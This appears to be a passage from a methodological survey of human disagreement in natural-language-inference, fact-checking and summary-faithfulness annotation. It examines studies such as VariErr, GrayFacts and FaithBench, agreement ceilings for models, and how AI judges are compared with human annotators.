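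That contradiction label may well be an error, since a missing fact doesn't make a statement false. But the annotator might have thought "false" covers any statement the text doesn't support. Jiang and colleagues were cautious in such cases. Among more than 1,400 LiveNLI responses, they identified only six whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. Six is a minimum count of errors, because people can write a sensible-looking explanation for a label they would withdraw on reflection.

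### Letting annotators judge their own labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset, VariErr, whose annotators had the chance to withdraw their labels. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics or members of the research team. In the first round, they each read the same 500 items, chose one or more labels for each item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. The round took each annotator about 26 hours, or three minutes an item, and produced 1,933 explanations in total.

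In the second round, at least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for an item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know". Each explanation received four judgments, one from the annotator who wrote it and three from the others, making 7,732 judgments in total.

An explanation passes self-validation if its author says yes to it in the second round. Several people may choose the same label for an item, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues call that label an error only if none of their explanations for it passes. They also report peer validation, in which an explanation passes if at least two of its author's three colleagues say yes.

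An item about newspaper preprints, which are advertising inserts, shows how the two tests work. The premise is that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels:

- **Entailment:** one person wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators rejected this explanation in the second round, including its author.
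- **Neutral:** two people pointed out that the premise gives only the lowest price, not the highest. All four annotators approved of both explanations.
- **Contradiction:** one person wrote that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The author later rejected this explanation, but two of the three colleagues approved of it.

Self-validation removes entailment and contradiction, leaving neutral as the only valid label. Peer validation removes entailment but keeps contradiction. The entailment label looks like a plain mistake. The contradiction label is less clearly a mistake, because although "as low as" sets only a minimum price, two trained colleagues found the reasoning for it acceptable. One of them had chosen neutral in the first round, which suggests that a person can give one label and still find another reasonable.

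Another item has an even clearer error. The premise is that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator correctly chose contradiction but also added an entailment label, explaining that "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker who doesn't understand something, so the explanation was probably meant for a different item. All four annotators rejected the explanation.

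Across the 500 items, both tests reduced the number of labels and increased agreement. The alpha in this table gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap.

| Stage | Explanations | Different labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After self-validation | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After peer validation | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If every item had one valid label and all other labels were errors, validation should have reduced the average number of labels per item to about 1. Annotators initially gave an average of 1.76 labels per item, and 1.50 remained after they validated their own labels. They therefore judged about a third of the extra labels to be errors, while their colleagues judged just over 60% to be errors.

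Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6%, contained a self-identified error. That figure can't refer to errors as they define them, because the items had 878 different labels in total before self-validation and 749 afterwards, so at most 129 items lost one. The 188 probably includes every item with at least one explanation that its author no longer approved of, even if another person's explanation kept the label valid. Choi counted 117 items with a rejected label among the 333 that started with more than one, so between 23% and 26% of all 500 items had a label that was an error.

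Even the lower figure doesn't apply to ordinary data, because all 500 items came from ChaosNLI's collection of items with close votes. Extra labels, whether valid or mistaken, are more common on these items than on easy ones.

### Corrections and conformity

A person who rejects their own explanation may have noticed a mistake or given in to the majority. The researchers removed the names to reduce social pressure, but each annotator still saw all the explanations for an item. Someone whose label appeared once, beside three explanations for another label, could tell they were outnumbered.

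When an annotator changes their mind, it can be hard to tell whether they have corrected a mistake or been persuaded. The premise of one item is that students of human misery can "savor its underlying sadness", and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose neutral because the text doesn't make clear whether the students will be delighted. Another chose entailment because savouring something implies delight. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own explanation and accepted the one for entailment. They may have realised that they had overlooked the meaning of "savor", or they may have been talked out of a reasonable answer. A third annotator stood by neutral, so the label was kept.

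Peer validation is more open to this objection. It removes explanations that most colleagues reject, so it would tend to raise agreement even if every explanation it removed were valid. The increase in alpha to 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that the remaining labels are more correct. Peer validation catches some mistakes, such as the misplaced explanation about the speaker, but it also removes readings that only one of the four people finds convincing.

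The difference is clearest for neutral labels. Colleagues rejected 118 explanations for neutral, but the people who wrote them stood by 92. Some of the writers were probably defending a mistake. Others may have required more evidence for entailment than their colleagues did, and readers of the Sir James item also disagree about how much evidence is enough.

Annotators often still defended their unpopular labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, the annotators who had assigned them judged only 35 to be errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random selection. Ranking the labels by the number of approvals from those annotators' colleagues found 47 errors, and ranking them by GPT-4's scores for the explanations found 46. A developer who deletes rare labels to clean up a dataset will remove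 some errors, but will remove more labels that somebody still defends.

The true share of error could be higher or lower than a third. Self-validation counts a change of mind under pressure as an error, which raises the estimate, but it also misses errors that an annotator repeats in the second round. For instance, someone who misunderstands what "contradiction" means will probably approve their own mistaken explanation a month later.

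### Differences between items and between people

If disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, most annotators should find the same items hard, whereas disagreement from individual interpretation should depend more on who is judging. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) compares these explanations using the VariErr data. It divides the variation into parts due to the item, the annotator, the occasion and the pairing of annotators, and concludes that individual interpretation describes the data better than a single shared truth.

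Three statistical models define error differently. The first counts any label other than the one with the most approvals as an error. In this model, the item matters most, with a variance of 0.55, compared with 0.09 for the annotator and 0.05 for the occasion. The second counts an explanation as an error if its own author later rejects it. In this model, the annotator matters most, with a variance of 1.41, and the variance for the item is almost zero.

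The second result measures how willing people are to reject their own explanations. Under this model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of them, while someone one standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21% and someone one standard deviation less self-critical rejects about 2%. Two people could differ this much even if they understood every sentence in the same way, so the result is weaker support for individual interpretation than it appears.

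The figure for occasions is also misleading. To test how often tiredness or distraction changes people's answers, they would have to label the same items on different days. VariErr has no such repetition, so Chew and colleagues coded each original label twice. The first coding records whether the label differs from the consensus, and the second also takes into account the annotator's later verdict on the explanation for it. Under the second coding, a label that differs from the consensus counts as correct if its annotator rejected the explanation. The entailment and contradiction labels in the preprint item therefore both count as correct, although the annotators who gave them had withdrawn them.

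The third model is the most informative. It predicts whether one annotator, the judge, will approve of an explanation by another, the labeller, and estimates four sources of variation:

| Source | What a high value means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Some people approve of more explanations than others do | 1.16 |
| Item | Some items attract fewer approvals from everyone | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | Some people are especially likely to approve of a particular person's explanations | 0.23 |
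| Labeller | Some people write explanations that everyone is more likely to approve of | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues also give a criterion for interpreting these numbers. If the item variance is much larger than the other three, the task behaves as if it had one shared truth. If the labeller and pair variances are much larger than the item variance, individual interpretation dominates. Their conclusion doesn't follow by this criterion, because the item variance is about four times the pair variance and dozens of times the labeller variance. The judge variance is larger than the item variance, so the data don't fit the shared-truth pattern either.

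Chew and colleagues rightly treat the judge variance as a sign of stable individual differences, but judges may differ only in strictness, which is a personal trait and not an alternative interpretation of the text. In their model, a typical judge approves of a typical explanation about 91% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would approve about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. One VariErr item depends on whether Tommy brought a picture down on his own head or on somebody else's. Three annotators approved of explanations for both entailment and neutral, while the fourth rejected all five explanations, including their own.

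The study also had only four judges, which is too few to estimate reliably how much annotators vary in strictness, even if the researchers knew exactly how strict each judge was. Under standard assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the variance in strictness would still run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. The estimate for pairs has another problem, because in four of the 16 pairs people judged their own explanations. If people favour their own work, the pair variance will rise even if no two annotators share an interpretation.

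These objections don't show that individual interpretation is rare. Most valid variation should appear in how a particular judge understands a particular item, and the third model has no term for that. Two annotators who disagree about "savor" may agree about nearly everything else, so their disagreement would add little to the pair variance and would mostly end up in the unexplained remainder. Each judge assessed nearly four explanations per item on average, so researchers could try adding the missing term with the existing data.

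The 92 neutral explanations that their writers defended against colleagues are more direct evidence of individual interpretation, but they come from the same four people. In a better test, a few dozen people would label the same items twice, several weeks apart, without seeing anyone else's reasons. People who chose a minority label by mistake should mostly not repeat it, while those who interpret the item differently should choose the same label again.

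## Do people agree on whether a source supports a claim?

The support check requires the same kind of judgment as NLI, but on harder material. An SNLI premise is one photo caption, but in *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had people check AI-written claims against nine or ten news articles at a time. With that much to read, annotators can disagree simply because one of them missed the relevant sentence.

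Claims also tend to have several parts. Metropolitansky and Larson's instructions give the example claim that India had overtaken China as the most populous country as of 2021. This is true only if India now has the largest population, reached that position by 2021, and took it from China. Articles that date the change to 2022 refute the claim, while articles that give no date don't provide enough evidence to judge it.

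Most benchmarks then reduce the verdict to two labels, supported or not supported. This removes one source of disagreement, because annotators no longer have to separate a contradiction from missing evidence. But they still have to decide how likely a conclusion must be to count as supported, which was the most common source of disagreement in Jiang and de Marneffe's taxonomy.

The standard is also often stricter. Dagan and colleagues let readers use ordinary knowledge of the world, whereas Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to ignore it. Under their instructions, the claim that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States lacks sufficient evidence if the articles don't mention it.

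### Four kinds of contested claim

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 159 claims whose support they considered debatable. They put 38% down to missing context, 30% to wording, 20% to outside knowledge and 10% to numerical precision. Their examples show how each arises:

- **Outside knowledge:** a document lists the consonants of the Araona language in phonetic symbols, and the claim is that they include the Spanish ñ. One of the symbols does stand for that sound, but only a reader who knows phonetics can tell.
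- **Paraphrase:** the betting company Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet, and a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The claim is that the company apologised. Some readers will accept that as an apology and others will call it an excuse.
- **Missing context:** an article describes a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson. Everything fits, but the article never gives a first name.
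- **Rounding:** an article puts the average American man's weight at 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198".

The last example hardly seems debatable, since "around" allows for a tenth of a pound. But the annotation instructions listed rounding as a possible point of debate, so an annotator looking for it will find it here. Such a list can help annotators notice contested cases, and it can also lead them to mark cases as debatable that they otherwise wouldn't.

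### Ambiguous or mislabelled

Seo and colleagues wanted to separate ambiguous claims from claims with a wrong label. They started with 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, about half of them labelled as supported. An AI model had already filtered out claims that make no sense on their own, such as those about an unexplained "this". Four AI models then checked every claim against its source. If a model disagreed with the benchmark's label, and three AI judges found no fault in its reasoning, the claim went to two of the researchers.

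This left 344 claims to check by hand, at about four minutes each. Both researchers judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. When neither saw anything debatable, they counted the official label as wrong if both accepted the reasoning and the model as wrong if both rejected it. They counted all other claims as ambiguous. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of the claims. After another round to correct their own slips, they had 117 mislabelled claims, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors.

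At least 9% of the whole collection was ambiguous and at least 7% was mislabelled. Both figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the claims on which the models accepted the official label. They could also be too high, because the researchers read a model's argument before giving their own verdict and it may sometimes have persuaded them. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the percentages to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered out the vaguest claims.

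The cleaning changed how fact-checking models ranked. Seo and colleagues put the unambiguous claims, with corrected labels, in a set called ClearFacts and the ambiguous ones in GrayFacts. They scored models by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label, then averages the scores for the two labels. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, came second of nine before the cleaning and fifth afterwards. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, while that of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Both models are old by now, but a developer choosing between them on these scores would have picked MiniCheck before the cleaning and o1 afterwards.

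On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, both far below the 40 or so that a coin flip would score. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways. Inconsistent labels could pull scores down towards chance, but not so far below it. A more likely cause is that each claim was included in GrayFacts because a leading model had rejected its official label, and similar models will tend to reject that label too.

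The same selection may have helped o1 on ClearFacts, where every corrected label matches a verdict that at least one large model had argued for. Seo and colleagues left the four models that selected the claims out of the ranking, but two of those four came from the same company as o1. The reversal is good evidence that rankings depend on how a benchmark handles disputed claims, but weaker evidence that o1 was the better fact-checker. More direct evidence that the GrayFacts claims are ambiguous comes from comparing models with each other instead of with the official labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed on 85% of ClearFacts but only 69% of GrayFacts.

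### Extra categories

If annotators disagree about how much outside knowledge they may use, one remedy is to give claims that depend on it their own label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI-written summaries. In one example, an article says that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he later collected his sixth. The summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain this.

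Ding and colleagues call this sentence "Out-Dependent". For a document D, outside knowledge E and a sentence s, the definition is:

D ⊭ s, and (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

An Out-Dependent sentence follows from the document combined with outside knowledge, but not from the document alone. A fabricated sentence doesn't follow from the document even with outside knowledge. Ambiguous sentences have several readings that would get different labels. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences and had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent one. They judged 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful, 9% Out-Dependent and less than 1% Ambiguous.

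Ding and colleagues don't report how often the two students agreed, with or without the new labels, so there is no evidence that the labels improved agreement. A second annotator reviewed each label after the first had chosen it, which probably caught mistakes but doesn't measure independent agreement.

The definition also creates a new boundary to disagree about, because Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of the document and knowledge of the world as external. Knowing that a novel is a book is clearly knowledge of language, but an annotator could reasonably say the same of linking "green jacket" to the Masters title, since golf fans use the phrase almost as another name for it. When Ding and colleagues gave their definitions to AI models, the models recognised few of the Out-Dependent sentences and labelled most of them faithful.

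FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark by Bao and colleagues, had used looser categories. "Benign" covers unsupported content that a reader would accept or welcome because common sense or world knowledge backs it up. "Questionable" covers cases where the answer "may differ depending on whom you ask". Ding and colleagues object that annotators can't apply these definitions consistently, and one of their examples supports this. An article reports five holes-in-one on one day of a golf tournament, which equalled a record. The summary says one player tied the record by scoring two. This is wrong, but one of FaithBench's four annotators labelled it benign and two labelled it questionable. Annotators may stop checking a summary when they have a label for uncertain cases.

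Ding and colleagues' corrections are not always better than the original labels. One article reports Turkey's claim that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators unanimously labelled this an unwanted hallucination. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because "its" could have more than one meaning, but most readers would surely take it to mean Turkey's.

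Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, used a broader "ambiguous" class, which includes any summary sentence with several correct readings that lead to different verdicts. For example, one summary says that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump had commented on both subjects, which the article doesn't support, or that Merkel was speaking after his comments and after Brexit.

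In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, professional linguists labelled 770 sentences from summaries of meetings, and 131 (17%) ended up as ambiguous. Ding and colleagues also judged single sentences from AI-written summaries, but only about 10% fell under their Ambiguous and Out-Dependent labels combined. The two studies used different texts and defined ambiguity differently. Koupaee and colleagues attribute 29% of their ambiguous cases to implicit reasoning, and Ding and colleagues would count some of those as faithful.

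To find ambiguous sentences automatically, Koupaee and colleagues set up a debate between four AI agents. They told two agents to start from the position that a summary was faithful and two from the position that it wasn't, then had them argue for up to three rounds. If both sides still had sound arguments, the sentence was probably ambiguous. A model that read the arguments reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, which is the average of its accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Guessing would score 50%, and the model reached 59% with only a list of ambiguity types. An AI agent can usually find something to say for an assigned position, which may be why the debates didn't lead to higher accuracy.

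Agreement between AI and human verdicts rose when Koupaee and colleagues removed the sentences that annotators had labeled ambiguous. If the label works, removing those sentences is almost certain to raise agreement, because annotators chose them as ones where the verdict could go either way. The rise doesn't show that people agree more about the same sentences when they can also label them ambiguous.

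### One verdict for many sentences

Many benchmarks ask for a single verdict on a whole summary, and one unsupported sentence usually makes the summary unfaithful. Under this rule, small differences between annotators add up. Suppose two people read a ten-sentence summary, and each independently rejects any given sentence 3% of the time. They will disagree about a single sentence 6% of the time, but about the whole summary 39% of the time.

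*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply the strict rule. Its four benchmarks had only one label for each summary, so five AI judges scored every sentence as 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. If a summary of three sentences scores 1, 1 and 0, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the lowest score than with the average.

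On two of the benchmarks, the labels correlated better with a judge's average score than with its lowest score, for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the labels had a correlation of 0.47 with the average score from Qwen3-32B, the biggest judge, and 0.39 with its lowest score.

A single mistake by the judge can change the lowest score. A judge that gets 12% of sentences wrong will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 64% of fully supported eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues worked out how high a judge's error rate could be on each benchmark before such mistakes would explain the result. They then had a person label 492 sentences, and every judge's error rate was below the limit.

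HaluEval may not contain any human verdicts, a problem they don't address. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator. The clearest remaining evidence comes from AggreFact-Other, a set of 644 short summaries. All five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. An annotator checked 28 of these flagged sentences and found 22 unsupported. Across all four benchmarks, the annotator found 61 of the 78 flagged sentences checked to be unsupported.

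These checks show that annotators let unsupported sentences through, but not that they judge a summary by averaging over its sentences. An annotator who applies the strict rule but notices only half of the errors will reject a summary with one error 50% of the time and a summary with three errors 88% of the time, so their labels would also follow the average. Better checking would help this annotator, but one who thinks a mostly accurate summary deserves to pass would need to apply a different rule.

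Judging smaller units should help in both cases. *LongEval* (2023) reports that 37 of 44 earlier papers had people evaluate whole summaries, and that annotators' scores differed less when they judged fine-grained units. Some of that reduction probably comes from the arithmetic of combining many small judgments into one score, which evens out individual differences. *STORYSUMM* (2024) reports low agreement even among experts who judged whole summaries of stories, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4.

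### Comparing the agreement figures

Metropolitansky and Larson also had people judge one claim at a time. Four freelancers and one of the researchers labelled 560 claims. The freelancers had passed a 42-claim test and received detailed feedback after it and after their first batch, but alpha was still only 0.49. About 74% of the final labels were "supported", and with that balance an alpha of 0.49 means two annotators disagreed on roughly one claim in five.

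The annotators could also mark a label as uncertain. On the 56% of claims that nobody marked, alpha was 0.68, and on the rest, it was 0.38. If the balance of labels was the same in both groups, pairs of annotators disagreed about 12% of the time on the unmarked claims and 24% on the marked ones. These marks were therefore more useful here than the confidence scores that Riedler and colleagues collected for captions, though a claim counted as marked if even one of its five annotators was uncertain. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements and found both errors and reasonable differences in interpretation, but they don't say how many of each.

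Agreement was much higher in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators labelled 300 AI answers to short questions and agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, kappa was 0.69, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.82, so TruthfulQA may not be harder to label.

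However, these annotators were judging whether an answer was wrong, not whether the reference supported it. They labelled an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or included a specific false detail, and they could search the web to check. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer adds that Paris is the capital of France, the addition is not a hallucination, even though the reference doesn't support it. People can often look up whether a detail is true, but they can't look up how strongly an article has to imply a claim to support it.

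| Study | What annotators decided | Who decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Whether about ten news articles support a claim | Four screened freelancers and a researcher | Alpha 0.49 |
| Seo and colleagues | Whether an AI verdict is correct and whether it is debatable | Two researchers per claim | 52% before correction |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Whether a summary sentence is ambiguous | Linguists, then two experts | Kappa 0.73 after expert review |
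| *STORYSUMM* | Whether a whole summary is faithful to a story | Experts | Kappa 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Whether a short answer contains a factual error | Two annotators | Kappa 0.81 |

Ranking the tasks by these numbers would be a mistake. Seo and colleagues measured agreement only on claims where an AI model had already disputed the label, so their 52% figure can't be used to estimate agreement on ordinary claims. Koupaee and colleagues calculated their kappa after two experts had reviewed both linguists' answers. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Two people who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of 0.80 if the two labels are equally common, but only 0.44 if one label makes up 90% of the data.

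That correction explains little of the gap between 0.49 and 0.81. If the short answers had the same balance of labels as the news claims, their 90% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.75. The rest of the gap probably comes from the longer sources and from the difference between checking support and checking facts. Nobody has had the same people do both tasks on the same claims, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

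### What guidelines can settle

Some instructions mainly prevent errors. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to split a claim into parts and to quote evidence for a "supported" verdict, which makes a wrong date harder to overlook. *FEQA* (2020) describes stepwise questions with a similar purpose. In a pilot, workers had disagreed about whether nonsense such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" was faithful to an article. With the new questions, annotators first decided whether a sentence made sense, so they could set nonsense aside before judging faithfulness.

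Other instructions make one of several defensible answers the correct one. A rule against outside knowledge would make the Nicklaus sentence unsupported, but a golf fan who judges the sentence supported hasn't misread anything. If everyone follows the rule, agreement will rise without anyone having corrected a mistake. The rule would still suit an auditor who needs to trace every statement to a document, but probably not a golf magazine.

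Valjakka and colleagues' experiments show that such a choice can greatly change how well an AI judge agrees with human labels. They had GPT-5.4 judge the same answers under two sets of instructions. The first told it to count anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination, and the second said that a missing detail isn't necessarily false. For answers written by Llama-3-8B, its kappa with the human labels was 0.31 under the first instructions and 0.78 under the second. The human annotators had used the second rule, so the lower agreement under the first doesn't necessarily mean the judge made mistakes.

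A longer version of the second instructions, with more rules for special cases, brought no consistent improvement. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, changing the criterion improved agreement, but adding a step-by-step structure had no detectable effect. People may respond differently from AI judges, but the results suggest that guideline writers should settle the main criterion before adding detail.

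Annotators must judge how strong the evidence is, whatever guidelines they follow. Metropolitansky and Larson asked annotators whether they would feel comfortable putting "According to the news articles" in front of the claim, and people differ in what they feel comfortable saying. Their annotators had long instructions, a screening test and two rounds of feedback, and still disagreed often. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much more they would have disagreed under lighter instructions.

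Of the 159 ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues collected, 30% are ambiguous because of outside knowledge or rounding, and a clear policy on both might settle most of them. Another 67% are ambiguous because of missing context or wording. A developer could settle the Richardson claim by requiring full names, but no general rule will determine whether "no offense was meant" is an apology.

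## What limit does disagreement set on a model trained or scored on human labels?

If no rule settles whether "no offense was meant" is an apology, annotators will keep disagreeing about it, and no model can agree with all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest score a model can reach against such labels. It is easy to calculate, but it limits only the model's score, and readers can easily mistake it for a limit on how well the model can judge.

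### One item, three labels

Suppose 60% of readers would label a pair entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. The probability that two randomly chosen readers both pick entailment is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For neutral it is 0.09 and for contradiction 0.01, so two such readers agree 46% of the time.

A model that always answers "entailment" agrees with a random reader 60% of the time. No other answer does better, so 60% is the highest possible rate for this item. Two random readers agree only 46% of the time, but the model beats that rate only because it always gives the most popular answer. So a developer who reports that a model agrees with people more often than people agree with each other hasn't shown that its judgment is superhuman.

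Many models give a probability for each label instead of a single answer. Developers often score these with the log loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator chose. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the readers' shares, and it then equals the entropy of those shares:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Predicting any other set of probabilities q raises the expected loss above this minimum by the divergence KL(p‖q). A model that gives entailment 98% and the other labels 1% each still has the best possible accuracy, 60%, but its expected loss is 1.85 nats, worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving each label one third.

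These limits assume that the model doesn't know who is answering. A model that knew each annotator's habits could predict individual answers better.

The limits also depend on the instructions. For one task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), the three researchers labelled 100 texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. They had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, which probably helped. But most of the newer language models they tested, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed with them more under the new rules.

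### How often a vote finds the majority

The majority label in a test set is an estimate of what most readers would say. If 60% of a population favours one of two labels, a five-person vote returns that label 68% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 65 people. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a 55–45 split needs about 270 and a 51–49 split nearly 6,800. At an even split no number is enough, because there is no majority. Even two panels of 100 chose the same majority label on only 86% of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI.

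On the item with three labels, a majority of five people will choose entailment 68% of the time and one of the other labels 17% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, no label gets three votes, and SNLI's rules would exclude the item. When there is a majority, it is for entailment about 80% of the time. The table below compares a random reader with a model that always answers "entailment".

| Label used for scoring | A random reader matches it | The model matches it |
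|---|---|---|
| One other reader's label | 46% | 60% |
| The majority of five other readers | 54% | 80% |
| The majority of all readers | 60% | 100% |

The model and the readers both score higher against a vote than against one reader's label, because voting removes some of the noise from the target. The fair comparison is therefore between the model's 80% and the readers' 54%, rather than their 46%.

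The same calculation works for a whole test set. Suppose readers split 60–30–10 on a fifth of the items and 95–5 on the rest. The ceiling on accuracy is 88% if each item has one person's label, and about 96% if each has the majority label of five people. If a model scored well above 88% on a large test with single labels, its training data probably included the answers.

### Scores, information and skill

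The claim that disagreement limits a model may refer to the score the model can get, the information in its labels or the skill it can acquire. A limit on the score or the information doesn't imply the same limit on skill.

The information limit is how much the labels can reveal about a correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each annotator independently finds the correct one 60% of the time. One label then provides only 0.03 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question, but the majority vote of 65 annotators is correct 95% of the time. If annotators instead split 60–40 because the sentence has two reasonable readings, collecting more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the split.

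A trained model can combine information from many items. Suppose 1,000 training pairs all depend on what "as low as" means, and each pair has one label from an annotator who independently gets the meaning right 60% of the time. About 600 labels will fit the right meaning. If the mistakes follow no other pattern, a model that learns one rule for all the pairs will almost certainly learn the right one, because the chance that most of the labels are wrong is less than one in a billion. The model will then be right about every such pair, but it will score about 60% against new single labels.

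Mistakes don't average out when most annotators make the same one. In Jiang and de Marneffe's hospital item, 97 of 100 people accepted the invented words "said the report". A thousand pairs like that would teach a model to accept invented sources. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, describe the extreme case, in which everyone is right on some items and everyone is wrong on the others, so voting has no benefit. If annotators are each right 80% of the time, a five-person vote is right 94% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they are all wrong on the same fifth of the items.

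Better ways of combining labels don't solve this problem. In tests on images with artificially corrupted labels, *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) reports that a statistical method called expectation maximisation often left fewer wrong labels than a simple vote. But such methods estimate how reliable each annotator is by comparing annotators' answers, so they can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that averaging across a panel of AI judges doesn't remove shared errors either.

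A model may still avoid the annotators' shared mistakes if it has learned from other sources. One that has learned phonetics can recognise the Spanish ñ in the list of Araona consonants even if most annotators can't. But if the majority label is "not supported", a benchmark will score its correct answer as wrong.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has two labels and the majority label is correct on 90% of items:

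| Model | Correct answers | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 90% |
| Makes a few mistakes, unrelated to the majority's | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the majority label 88% of the time | 80% | 88% |

The model that is correct 80% of the time outscores the one that is correct 95% of the time. Training on the same labels would also push a model towards the majority's mistakes.

### Replacing an annotator with an AI judge

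Developers who want to replace human annotators with an AI judge need to show that it is at least as good as the people it replaces. Many compare how often the judge matches the majority label with how often two people agree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, a judge choosing the more persuasive of two arguments matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. Much of that gap arises because a majority label is easier to match than one person's label. People who agree with each other 56% of the time would match the majority of a large panel up to 67% of the time. The same paper also used a fairer check, which left out one annotator at a time and compared both that annotator and the judge with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the annotator in 84% of these comparisons, including ties.

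He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this kind of comparison in detail. In one of their datasets, six volunteers rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code, explained the reason for the change. For 200 of the messages, the ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. On these, agreement between GPT-4 and the median rating had an alpha of 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the human raters, so GPT-4 seemed far ahead.

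GPT-4's lead nearly disappeared when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, which gave an alpha of 0.57. The remaining gap of 0.06 was not statistically significant. GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead when they measured its agreement with individual raters instead of the median. Over all 400 messages, however, it scored 0.75 and the held-out raters scored 0.78. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better than a held-out rater on the 200 disputed messages.

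Selecting disputed items also puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose you toss two coins many times and keep only the tosses on which they differ. The two coins never match on those tosses, but a third coin matches each of them half the time, only because it played no part in the selection. Similarly, people agree poorly on items chosen because those same people disagreed.

He and colleagues showed this with ratings of code summaries. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. They then had one of the human raters act as the judge and selected summaries by how much the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with only 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo. The raters were scoring code summaries, not judging entailment, but both problems can arise wherever people disagree.

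Another approach is to put the model on the panel and check whether agreement falls. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, do this by resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels.
3. Replace one human label on each item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat the process 300 times. The model passes if replacing the labels increases disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

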